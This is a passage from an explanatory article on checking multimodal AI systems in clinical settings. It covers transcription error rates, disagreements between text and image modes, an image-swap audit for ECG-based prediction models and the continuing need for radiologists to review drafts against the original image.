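The system transcribes such forms, and people check part of its output. The researchers report an accuracy of over 97.5 percent with two thirds less manual work. If that is the accuracy per field and errors are independent, only about 60 percent of forms with 20 fields would be entirely correct. Poor scans are harder to transcribe. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025), conventional transcription software got 17 to 28 percent of the words wrong on 60 noisy ultrasound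 reports, though multimodal language models did better. Someone therefore has to compare the important values with the original. Transcription also works only for documents, because describing a radiograph in words already requires someone to interpret it.

Running both text and image modes roughly doubles the number of requests and creates work for reviewers. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) found that text and image versions of nonclinical documents led to different outcomes on about 19 to 25 percent of questions. If a hospital saw the same rate, it would have to review about a fifth to a quarter of answers or accept some disagreements without review.

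For radiographs and ECGs, a hospital can run an image-swap audit before it uses a system. *ECG Mirage* (2026) proposes a rule for models that predict outcomes from a patient's records and an ECG image. The prediction error with the patient's own ECG must be lower than both the error with no ECG and the error with an ECG from a patient who had a different outcome. Suppose the error is 0.45 with no ECG, 0.40 with the patient's own and 0.39 with the other patient's. The model fails the audit because, although either ECG reduces the error, the patient's own doesn't reduce it more than the other patient's.

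The audit needs cases with known outcomes and should include any earlier reports that the system will receive in practice. Because the audit result is an average, a system can pass and still miss many individual changes. Four of the chest X-ray systems tested by Lotfinia and colleagues used the images overall but missed many such changes.

Individual reports therefore still need human review, which works only if the reviewer looks at the original image or document. Radiologists could note their own main findings before opening the draft, which would make a copied "no fluid" easier to spot. This would take some of the time the draft was meant to save.
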